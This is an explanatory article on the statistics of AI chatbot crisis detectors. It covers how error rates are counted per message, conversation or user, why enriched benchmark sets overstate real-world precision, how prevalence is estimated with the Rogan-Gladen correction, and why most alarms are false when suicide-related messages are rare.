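# Base rates and predictive value in AI crisis detection: from benchmark error rates to real conversations

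## What does a crisis detector do, and how are its errors counted?

A crisis detector is an automated part of an AI chat service that marks a message or conversation as showing a possible mental-health crisis, most often suicidal thinking or self-harm. It may be a small statistical model, a large language model following written instructions, or a simple rule such as a keyword list. A positive result is called a flag, or alarm. Services need detectors because millions of people, many with no diagnosis or treatment, now bring their distress to chatbots, and no human staff could read all of it. Designs vary between companies, and Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that writes industry guidance, calls the ways chatbots detect, evaluate and respond to risk "often opaque".

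Test results for these detectors can look very good. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter from the health-technology company Verily missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms on 1,800 test messages. How reassuring these results are depends on what the testers counted and which messages they chose.

### What a detector reads

The smallest unit a crisis detector can assess is a single message. "I won't be needing it after Friday" is harmless in a chat about a gym membership and alarming after an hour of talk about wanting to die. A detector that reads one message at a time will get one of these cases wrong, but it could get both right by reading the whole conversation. Some warning signs appear in other conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual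 notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier worrying exchanges. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern comes up.

A detector's error rate depends on whether errors are counted per message, per conversation or per user. Suppose someone sends forty messages in one conversation, and twelve of them indicate a crisis. A detector that flags only three of those twelve has a miss rate of 75% per message, but its miss rate per conversation and per user is zero because it flagged the person at least once.

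Some related detectors check the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block a reply when it goes against the model's safety training. The company admitted that the classifiers had failed to block some replies that they should have, usually because they rated the content as less severe than it was.

### How it decides

A classifier in the narrow sense is a small, fast model. A common design turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures roughly what the text is about, and computes a score from those numbers. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it. A classifier misses a serious message when it underestimates the severity and scores the message below the threshold.

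A language-model judge is slower and costs more. The operator gives a large model a definition of what to look for, with examples and exceptions, and asks whether the text fits. Because the answer can change from run to run, operators often ask several times and take the majority answer.

Many systems put the two in sequence. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared all three arrangements at Microsoft, though its detectors looked for risky behaviour in the chatbot's replies, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging attachment, and not for users in crisis. On replies that a human had labelled, the judge alone found 78% of the real cases, and 80% of its flags were correct. The sequence found 76%, and 86% of its flags were correct. The results differ mostly because the sequence flags a reply only if both the classifier and the judge flag it. The judge can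 remove the classifier's false alarms, but it can't recover cases the classifier missed. The team therefore set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of real cases in the tuning data.

The sequence's advantage is that it needs fewer judge calls than the judge alone, with 73% fewer on the labelled test data and 97.1% fewer on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The reduction is probably larger on WildChat just because ordinary conversations contain much less for the first stage to pass on.

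Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, uses the same two-step design to screen users' messages. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe a fast embedding-based model that scans the messages and is meant to miss as few crises as possible. A slower language model then checks the messages that the first one flags. Neither model has access to the chatbot's output, so the detector and the chatbot can each catch a crisis that the other misses.

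### What a flag sets off

The mildest consequence of a flag is a notice with a helpline number. Anthropic runs a small classifier over active conversations on Claude.ai, and a flag brings up a banner with local crisis services. In Ash, a confirmed flag also puts the chatbot under closer safety monitoring for up to five turns. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions another response, re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models.

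Other flags reach people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult user can nominate a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, ideally within an hour. The contact gets a short message, without any of the chat, only if the reviewers share the concern. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts can already receive alerts from OpenAI. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* announced similar alerts in July 2026 and said the company was working on ways to alert first responders when someone appears to be at imminent risk. Schenck's *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (2026) reports that Google seems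 to be preparing parent alerts for its Gemini chatbot too.

The harm from a false alarm varies widely across this range. A novelist who sees a helpline banner loses a second or two, but a mistaken alert to a teenager's parents may do the teenager much more harm.

The action also affects what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag fiction about suicide, and the company's protocol for these conversations extends detection to users who are worried about somebody else. A flag therefore means roughly that crisis resources might be useful. If the same flags were scored on whether the user is in crisis, many would count as errors.

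### Noticing, answering and predicting

Published figures on chatbots and suicide measure at least three different abilities, and it is easy to quote one as if it were another.

Detection means noticing that a crisis is present, and response is what the chatbot then writes. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots. The test's scoring guide has one heading for detecting potential risk and others for asking about it directly, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation and respecting the limits of an AI, so a chatbot can pass on detection and fail on all the others.

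Graders also agree more on detection than on response quality. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three leading language models grade 3,000 chatbot messages from simulated conversations. Their agreement score was 0.80 on whether a crisis was present and 0.24 on the empathy of the replies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The Gemini judge marked 9.7% of crisis replies as failures, while the Claude judge marked 30.8%. Agreement among models doesn't make them right, but a threefold gap means that a figure for response quality depends heavily on the grader.

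Most of the percentages that companies publish measure how well a model responds. Anthropic's figure of 98.6% for its Claude Opus 4.5 model is the share of single messages with clear risk that the model answered appropriately. In longer simulated conversations, the share was 86%. OpenAI's 91% for a 2025 version of GPT-5 also measures replies, in deliberately difficult conversations. None of these is a detection rate, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give the share of crises that a detector missed.

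Predicting who will later attempt suicide or harm themselves is harder still. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies, found that algorithms for this task identified between 45% and 82% of the people who went on to die by suicide or to need hospital treatment for self-harm. Those studies judged algorithms against later events, whereas a crisis detector is judged against what the text shows now. Flagging a user who describes a suicide plan but never acts on it is correct as detection but wrong as prediction. The same is true of not flagging a user who gives no sign and dies by suicide a week later. A detector's 99% therefore does not mean that it can foresee 99% of suicides.

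The end-to-end failure measure covers both detection and response. An end-to-end failure is a real crisis in which neither the detector's banner nor the chatbot's reply offered crisis help. Stamatis and colleagues made this their main measure for Ash. A crisis the detector misses is not an end-to-end failure if the chatbot gives the helpline number anyway.

### Counting errors on 200 prompts

To count errors, testers need a standard to treat as the truth. The older term is "gold standard", but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* notes that researchers increasingly write "reference standard" because the standard itself is often open to doubt. For crisis detectors, the standard is usually clinicians' judgement, and clinicians disagree. In the VERA-MH study, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations under the five headings, and all three gave the same rating 74.7%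 of the time. For nearly all the rest, the team treated the majority rating as the truth.

Suppose, then, that clinicians have sorted 200 invented test prompts into 100 crises and 100 non-crises, and that a detector has read them all.

| | Crisis | Not a crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 5 | 104 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 95 | 96 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Every standard measure is one number in this table divided by another.

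| Measure | What is divided | By what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | all crises (100) | all prompts (200) | 50% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | flagged crises (99) | all crises (100) | 99% |
| False negative rate | missed crises (1) | all crises (100) | 1% |
| Specificity | unflagged non-crises (95) | all non-crises (100) | 95% |
| False positive rate | flagged non-crises (5) | all non-crises (100) | 5% |
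| Positive predictive value (precision) | flagged crises (99) | all flags (104) | 95.2% |
| Negative predictive value | unflagged non-crises (95) | all unflagged prompts (96) | 99.0% |
| False omission rate | missed crises (1) | all unflagged prompts (96) | 1.0% |

Sensitivity and the false negative rate add up to 100%, because every crisis is either flagged or missed. Specificity and the false positive rate also add up to 100%, as do negative predictive value and the false omission rate.

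People go wrong by confusing the denominators. Sensitivity, specificity and their complements use the column totals of the first table, so they describe what the detector did given the truth. The predictive values and the false omission rate use the row totals, so they describe what was true given the detector's output. Someone designing a detector tends to think in columns, but a reviewer with a queue of flags has only the rows, because the reviewer doesn't yet know which flags are correct.

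The single missed crisis is 1% of the crises (the false negative rate), 1.04% of the unflagged prompts (the false omission rate), and 0.5% of all the prompts. The first two figures are so close only because the tester made half the prompts crises. Here, "the detector misses 1%" could describe either rate without readers noticing the ambiguity.

A false negative rate based on one miss is also imprecise. With 1 miss in 100 crises, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The 100 non-crises don't narrow that interval, because only crises can be missed. Verily's filter, with 9 misses, has an interval of 0.5% to 1.9%.

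### Why testers use enriched sets

That last point is the main reason test sets differ so much from real traffic. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 200 messages would most likely contain none, so sensitivity could not be calculated. Collecting 100 crises would take around 200,000 messages, and clinicians would have to read all of them to find the crises.

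So testers build an enriched test set, in which crises, or especially hard cases, are far more common than in real traffic. Medicine used this approach first. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is guidance from the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, on software that marks suspicious spots in medical images. It accepts that a trial under real clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is very rare, and allows tests on past cases with extra diseased patients added. It also allows a "stress test" with more difficult cases than a clinic would normally see. It warns that either change will probably alter how well the doctors using the software perform.

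Even prompts designed to provoke risky replies may produce few positives. Akpinar and colleagues wrote such prompts for chatbots, but only 2.7% of their labels were positive, partly because they checked every reply for eight behaviours when its prompt had targeted one. For the human check, they chose replies to get enough of each kind instead of taking a uniform random sample.

Enrichment changes both the prevalence, which the tester sets by hand, and the case mix, which is the blend of explicit, indirect, mild and severe crises and of easy and confusable non-crises. The same detector will do far better on 100 blunt statements of intent and 100 requests for recipes than on 100 veiled hints and 100 song lyrics about death, although both sets are enriched. OpenAI tests replies on examples it picks because they are likely to draw a bad answer, and it cautions that the resulting error rates "are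 not representative of average production traffic".

Verily's detector missed 9 crises in a set of 1,800 messages, about half of which were crises, for a false negative rate of 1%. That rate may differ in ordinary conversations, where crises are rare and no tester chose the wording.

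## How common are crises in real conversations?

The best-known estimates come from ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users and messages showed three kinds of possible trouble.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent) |
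| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the user column would count them more than once. The suicide figure for messages includes implicit hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan, but the figure for users doesn't, so we can't divide one by the other to estimate how many such messages a person in crisis sends.

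Even small percentages of ChatGPT's users amount to many people. The newsletter Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, out of 800 million weekly users, 1.2 million (0.15%) show signs of suicidal plans each week and 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new percentages, and neither did the company's post in May about recognising context. If the 0.15% rate still held in February, which outsiders have no good way to check, it came to about 1.35 million people.

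OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, a slight change in how it counts them can shift its estimates a good deal. If the estimated share is 0.05%, or 5 messages in 10,000, wrongly counting 5 more harmless messages in every 10,000 doubles the estimate. OpenAI also expects that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change.

### Other definitions and other users

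The choice of definition can change a measured rate even more than classification errors do. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. Under a strict definition, which required an identifiable real person to explicitly seek help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of the conversations were about mental health. Under a loose definition, which required only some mental-health content, 4.90% were, or 23 times as many. Neither figure measures how common crises are. The team recommends that future studies report crises, clinical help-seeking and general emotional talk separately, which would at least prevent people from comparing rates for different categories.

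Many of the larger published percentages describe these wider categories. Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations on Claude.ai were "affective", but most of those were about relationships or coaching. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports that put the share of AI users who use it for their mental health between 3% and 70%. They approximate the share at 27%, but warn that mixed data sources and the lack of standard definitions confound that figure. These percentages don't contradict OpenAI's 0.15%, because the wider categories include cases that OpenAI's figure leaves out, such as someone asking a chatbot how to sleep better before an exam.

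Crises are more common on services that people use because they are struggling. The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash found a prevalence of about 1%. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) surveyed users of Sona, another chatbot for psychological wellbeing. They gave 624 adults a standard depression questionnaire that includes an item on thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself in the past two weeks, and 13% reported at least some such thoughts. In a second group of 650, whom the team selected for having at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5% did.

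The 13% figure for Sona's users is almost ninety times OpenAI's 0.15%. Some of that gap must be real, but part of it arises because the questionnaire item covers much milder thoughts than suicidal planning, and over two weeks instead of one. Both groups also came from online panels of research volunteers, who may differ from people who find the app themselves.

Asking people about suicidal thoughts also gives a different rate from waiting for them to bring the thoughts up. In the second Sona group, a language model read each transcript after the conversation ended and alerted clinicians to any evidence of suicidal thinking. Glasner and colleagues counted 50 of these alerts over 30 days. Even if each had come from a different person, that would be 7.7% of the group, well below the 20.5% who had reported such thoughts on the questionnaire. The alerts may have missed some disclosures, but many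 people probably never mentioned their suicidal thoughts. An estimate from chat text, such as OpenAI's, counts only people who show signs in what they write, and the number having suicidal thoughts is likely higher.

### Messages, conversations and users

Suppose 10,000 people each have five ten-message conversations with a chatbot in one week, and 15 of them are in crisis. In the first case below, each of the 15 sends six crisis messages in one conversation and none in the other four. In the second, each sends six crisis messages in every conversation.

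| Unit counted | Crisis in one conversation | Crisis in all five |
|---|---|---|
| Users (10,000) | 15, or 0.15% | 15, or 0.15% |
| Conversations (50,000) | 15, or 0.03% | 75, or 0.15% |
| Messages (500,000) | 90, or 0.018% | 450, or 0.09% |

The message rate rises fivefold between the two columns, although no more people are in crisis. If a company's message rate goes up, more people may be in crisis, or the same people may be talking about it more.

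Real use is spread much less evenly than this. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, 2026) covers 5,082 paying users of an app called Mental, who held 59,602 sessions. Nearly a third of the users had only one session, and those sessions make up 2.6% of the total. Any per-session rate on that app therefore mostly describes its regular users. It will be higher than the per-user rate if regular users are more distressed than people who try the app once, and lower if they are less distressed.

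Researchers can limit the weight of heavy users when they draw a sample. For a study of the personal guidance people seek from Claude, Anthropic took 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. But if the filter keeps one conversation per person, the count misses any crisis in that person's other conversations.

A user rate also depends on the length of the period it covers. If 0.15% of a fixed group of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could range from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week. OpenAI's weekly figure is compatible with either extreme.

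A tester also cannot always work out the number of crisis conversations from the number of crisis messages. OpenAI says that warning signs can add up only over a whole conversation, and such a conversation may count as a crisis even if none of its messages does.

### What the unit does to false alarms and misses

The filter in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* raised 7 false alarms on roughly 900 harmless test messages, a false positive rate of about 0.8% per message. If a detector with that rate checks each message separately in a harmless 40-message conversation, each message has a 99.2% chance of not being flagged. If the detector's errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one message doesn't change the chance of one on the next, the chance that it flags none of the 40 messages is 0.992^40, or about 73%. The chance that it flags the conversation at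 least once is therefore about 27%.

| Harmless messages in the conversation | Chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 40 | 27% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 200 | 80% |

Longer conversations also make crises easier to detect, because several crisis messages give the detector several chances. A detector that catches only 60% of crisis messages would catch at least one of three about 94% of the time, again if its errors are independent. So when a tester scores whole conversations instead of single messages, and counts a conversation as flagged if any message in it is flagged, the same detector has higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

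The independence assumption is hard to believe, though. With a sensitivity of 99% per message, it implies that a detector would miss only one in a million people who send three crisis messages. But the messages in a conversation come from one person, on one subject, in one style. Someone who hints at suicide in slang the detector doesn't recognise, or writes in a language it handles badly, will probably keep doing so.

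Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% per message. If its misses were independent, it would catch 99.97% of people who send five crisis messages. At the other extreme, 80% of people in crisis might write in a way it always recognises, and the other 20% in a way it never does. If everyone sends five messages, its sensitivity is then 80% both per message and per person, and its sensitivity per person would be no better if everyone sent fifty.

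False alarms cluster for the same reason. A conversation about a spreadsheet is very unlikely to set off a crisis detector, while a crime novelist working through a death scene may set it off repeatedly. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations are on confusable subjects like the death scene, and the detector flags 40% of the messages in those conversations and none in the rest. The false positive rate per message is again 0.8%, but the detector now flags at least one message in only about 2% of harmless 40-message conversations, compared with 27% when errors were assumed to be independent.

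If 0.8% of messages trigger a false alarm, the share of 40-message conversations with at least one could be anywhere from 0.8% to 32%. It would be 0.8% if false alarms fill whole conversations, and 32% if no conversation has more than one. Assuming errors are independent gives 27%, which is near the top of that range, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast. Finding the actual figure requires counting errors on whole conversations.

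Detectors that use context complicate this further. A detector that rereads the whole conversation after each new message processes nearly the same text every time, so its errors tend to repeat. Sona's detector avoids this problem by classifying each transcript once, after the conversation ends. It therefore has one chance to raise a false alarm and one to catch a crisis, and it can't raise an alert during the conversation.

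### Measuring prevalence with an imperfect detector

No company can have clinicians read every conversation, so an estimate of prevalence in traffic on this scale has to rely on an automated detector. The estimate is then partly circular, because how likely a flag is to be correct depends on the prevalence, which can't be estimated without knowing how many flags are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

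Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the standard remedy is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation, which is short. Flags come from two places. Real crises contribute sensitivity × prevalence, and harmless items contribute (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). The flag rate, meaning the share of all items that the detector flags, is the sum:

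flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.2% flags 0.849% of messages. The top of the fraction is 0.00849 + 0.992 − 1 = 0.00049, and the bottom is 0.99 + 0.992 − 1 = 0.982. Dividing gives about 0.0005, or 0.05%, the same as OpenAI's estimate for messages.

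Changing the specificity by 0.05 percentage points can reduce the estimate to zero or double it. If the specificity is 99.15% instead of 99.2%, with everything else unchanged, the numerator becomes 0.00849 + 0.9915 − 1 = −0.00001. This makes the estimate slightly negative, and since a prevalence can't be negative, the usual practice is to report it as zero. If the specificity is 99.25%, the estimate is 0.10%.

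A detector with a specificity of 99.2% would flag 0.8% of messages even if there were no crises. Only the remaining 0.049 percentage points of the flag rate are evidence of crises, so a small error in the 0.8% figure can make the estimate of how common crises are badly wrong. Sensitivity matters far less. If it were 80% instead of 99%, the estimate would rise from 0.05% to 0.06%.

Testers rarely know specificity nearly this precisely. With 7 false alarms in about 900 harmless messages, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from roughly 0.3% to 1.6%. Across that interval, with the same flag rate of 0.849%, the formula gives a prevalence between zero and about 0.55%. To estimate the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, a tester would need roughly 120,000 reliably labeled harmless messages, and even that would barely be enough to distinguish a prevalence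 of 0.05% from zero.

Researchers in other fields who use language models as judges have recently run into this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for such judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a labelled sample. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from 3 labels, and three of the four corrected estimates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled the uncertainty more carefully, redrawing the sensitivity, specificity and flag rate 10,000 times and applying the correction to each draw, so that the final interval reflected uncertainty in all three.

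The correction also assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rates in the labelled sample as in the traffic, and that both use the same definition of a positive. McBain and colleagues' classifier, for example, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% on 370 human-labelled conversations. Under the loose definition, it flagged 4.90% of the whole collection, which is less than the 5% expected from false alarms if none of the conversations were about mental health. On these rounded figures, the corrected prevalence of mental-health conversations is zero.

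That can't be right. In the paper's labelled sample, two thirds of the classifier's flags were correct. Together with the sensitivity and specificity, this implies that about 10% of the sample was about mental health, twice the share that the classifier flagged in the full collection. A random sample of 370 should not differ that much by chance. Perhaps the reviewers' yes-or-no label was broader than the rule behind the 4.90%. Whatever the cause, the sample's error rates and the full collection's flag rate seem to be based on different ways of counting.

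A similar mismatch arises when sensitivity and flag rate are measured in different units. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of turns, the formula gives a true rate between 29% and 56%. But the sensitivity was per type of defect and the flag rate was per turn, so the paper offers this range only as an order of magnitude. The same caution would apply to an estimate that combined a detector's sensitivity per message with its flag rate per conversation. In one of the paper's datasets the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can help there, because a weak detector can return zero flags for very different numbers of real cases.

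The formula gives no estimate when sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, because the detector then flags crises and harmless messages equally often, and its flag rate is the same whatever the prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that estimates become unstable well before that point, as the bottom of the fraction gets small. Crisis detectors with good test results are far from having this problem, but the top of the fraction is still difficult for them because it is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

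A company can solve part of the problem by having clinicians read a random sample of the flags. Multiplying the share that turn out to be real by the flag rate gives the prevalence of crises that the detector caught, without an estimate of specificity. This still leaves out the crises that the detector missed. OpenAI doesn't say whether clinicians checked its flags this way, or whether its 0.05% is a raw flag rate or a corrected one. It also gives no sensitivity or specificity for the system behind the estimate, so outsiders can't redo the calculation. The figure is good enough to show that crisis messages are rare, but the true share could plausibly be several times higher or lower.

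## Why are most alarms false when crises are rare?

Imagine that Verily's filter reads one million messages and that 0.05% of them are crises, the same share of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI estimates are suicide-related. Then 500 messages are crises and 999,500 are not. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* reports that the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2% in a test. If those rates hold here, the filter flags 495 of the 500 crises. It also flags 0.8% of the other 999,500 messages, or 7,996.

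| | Crisis | Not a crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 495 | 7,996 | 8,491 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 991,504 | 991,509 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 495 divided by 8,491, or about 6%. The filter raises about sixteen false alarms for each crisis it catches.

On the test set, 891 of the filter's 898 flags were correct, a predictive value of 99.2%. The whole difference comes from the mix of messages. If half of the million messages were crises, the filter would catch 495,000 of them and raise 4,000 false alarms. Lowering the prevalence to 0.05% divides the correct flags by a thousand but only doubles the false alarms, because the number of harmless messages doubles.

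The 6% is an illustration, and the two figures behind it don't quite match. OpenAI's 0.05% covers only suicide, whereas Verily's filter is also meant to detect abuse, psychosis, eating disorders and several other kinds of crisis. If all of these crises together made up 0.2% of messages, the predictive value would be about 20%. The specificity is also uncertain. With the base rate kept at 0.05%, the predictive value ranges from 3% to 14% across the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate. Most alarms are false in all of these cases.

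### The formula, and a version with odds

The same calculation works for any detector. Dividing every count by the total number of messages turns it into a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance of a flag given a crisis into the chance of a crisis given a flag. The top of the fraction is the share of all messages that are correctly flagged crises, and the bottom is the flag rate. For the million messages, the formula gives 0.000495 / (0.000495 + 0.007996), which is again 5.8%.

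A version with odds is easier to do in one's head. The odds of a crisis are the number of crises divided by the number of non-crises, so before the filter has read anything they are 500 to 999,500, or 1 to 1,999. These are the prior odds. The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change them:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.99 / 0.008 ≈ 124

In words, the filter is 124 times as likely to flag a crisis message as a harmless one. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after a flag:

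1/1,999 × 124 ≈ 0.062, or about 1 to 16

Odds of 0.062 correspond to a probability of 0.062 / 1.062, or 5.8%.

This version is useful because it separates the detector's error rates, which determine the likelihood ratio, from the prevalence of crises, which determines the prior odds. On a half-and-half test set, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the odds that a flag is correct are 124 to 1, a probability of 99.2%. At a prevalence of 2%, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the odds that a flag is correct are about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71.6%, which is the figure the Verily team published for that prevalence.

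A flag can be strong evidence of a crisis and still usually be wrong. Here, a flag raises the probability of a crisis more than a hundredfold, from 0.05% to 5.8%. A reviewer who read all 8,491 flagged messages would find 495 crises, compared with about four in the same number of messages picked at random.

### How specific would a detector have to be?

The table gives the positive predictive value of a detector with a sensitivity of 99%.

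| Prevalence | Specificity 95% | 99% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 33.1% | 49.8% |
| 0.5% | 9.0% | 33.2% | 38.3% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| 2% | 28.8% | 66.9% | 71.6% | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 68.8% | 91.7% | 93.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Raising specificity from 95% to 99.95% changes predictive value only slightly in the bottom row, where half the conversations are crises. In the top row, it raises the share of flags that are real crises from one in a hundred to one in two. A tester who looks only at predictive value on a half-and-half set would therefore barely notice a difference in specificity, the property that matters most in use.

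If a detector catches nearly every crisis, half of its alarms are real when its false positive rate roughly equals the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.05%, that means about one false alarm per 2,000 ordinary messages. Verily's filter raised one false alarm per 129 ordinary messages in its test. On a second set of messages, its specificity was only 85.9%, so at 0.05% prevalence about 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

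Better sensitivity hardly raises the predictive value. A filter that caught all 500 crises and still raised 7,996 false alarms would have a predictive value of 5.9% instead of 5.8%.

Verily's test set was too small to show that a detector's false positive rate was low enough. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, and Verily's set had 900.

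The Verily team calculated how its filter would perform at lower prevalences and concluded that even the best models will "inevitably produce a substantial number of false alarms". The lowest prevalence it used was 0.5%, at which the filter's predictive value is 38.3%. A prevalence of 0.5% may be a sensible minimum for a health service, but it is ten times OpenAI's estimate for suicide-related messages on ChatGPT.

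The team also tested a general-purpose moderation model from OpenAI, which raised one false alarm on the 900 harmless messages but caught only 41.9% of the crises. At those rates, it would catch about 210 of the 500 crises in the million messages and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its predictive value would be 17%, nearly three times that of Verily's filter, but it would miss 290 crises, compared with 5 for Verily's filter. A detector can therefore have a higher predictive value simply because it flags very little. The comparison is a little unfair, because the test included kinds of crisis that the moderation model doesn't cover.

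In its footnote about tolerating false positives, OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision (predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). It compares its problem to testing for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For such a disease, a test with the error rates of Verily's filter would flag about 81 healthy people for every sick one.

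OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 messages contains possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector for these signs would need about one-fifth the false positive rate of a suicide detector to reach the same predictive value.

### An old argument in psychology

Psychologists made this argument in the 1950s. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent event. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen extended the argument to psychological tests in general.

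Meehl and Rosen held that a test must lead to more correct decisions than someone could make from the base rate alone. They complained that authors almost never reported base rates, which made most published tests difficult or impossible to judge.

Verily's filter would fail this standard on the million messages. Someone who knew only the base rate could flag nothing and make 500 errors. The filter makes 8,001, of which 5 are misses and the rest false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, is 99.95% when nothing is flagged and 99.2% with the filter. This is a good reason to ignore accuracy figures for crisis detectors but a poor reason to switch the filter off, because accuracy gives a missed suicidal message the same weight as an unneeded helpline banner.

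According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), Meehl and Rosen had noticed their colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as its predictive value. Someone making this mistake with a crisis detector would hear that it flags 99% of crises and conclude that 99% of its flags are crises. The two percentages are equal only if the detector raises as many flags as there are crises. That was nearly true in Verily's test, with 898 flags for 900 crises, so confusing the two would have caused little error there. In the million messages there are 17 flags for every crisis, so the predictive value is one seventeenth of the sensitivity.

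Later experiments found the same neglect of base rates, but most used hypothetical problems with numbers supplied by the experimenter. In the 1993 study, people made judgements about personality and supplied their own base rates. They still treated the two conditional probabilities as equal, even when their base rates implied that the two had to differ.

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent base-rate neglect. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a question that the researcher David Eddy put to an informal group of about 100 physicians. A woman with a 1% risk of breast cancer has a positive mammogram, and the test has a sensitivity of 79.2% and a specificity of 90.4%. The probability that she has cancer is 7.7%, but Eddy reported that physicians gave too little weight to the 1%. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian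 strategies* (2026) found varying degrees of base-rate neglect in many surgeons' answers to similar problems. In one problem, a scan with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75% suggests a wrist fracture in a patient whose prior risk was 5%. The probability of a fracture is still only about 15%.

### Why counts are easier than percentages

People do better when the same problem is stated in counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies, rather than percentages. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, give an example adapted from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. In the percentage version, 0.01% of a population is addicted to heroin, 100% of addicts have fresh needle marks, and 0.19% of other people do too. The task is to find the probability that a person with fresh marks is an addict.

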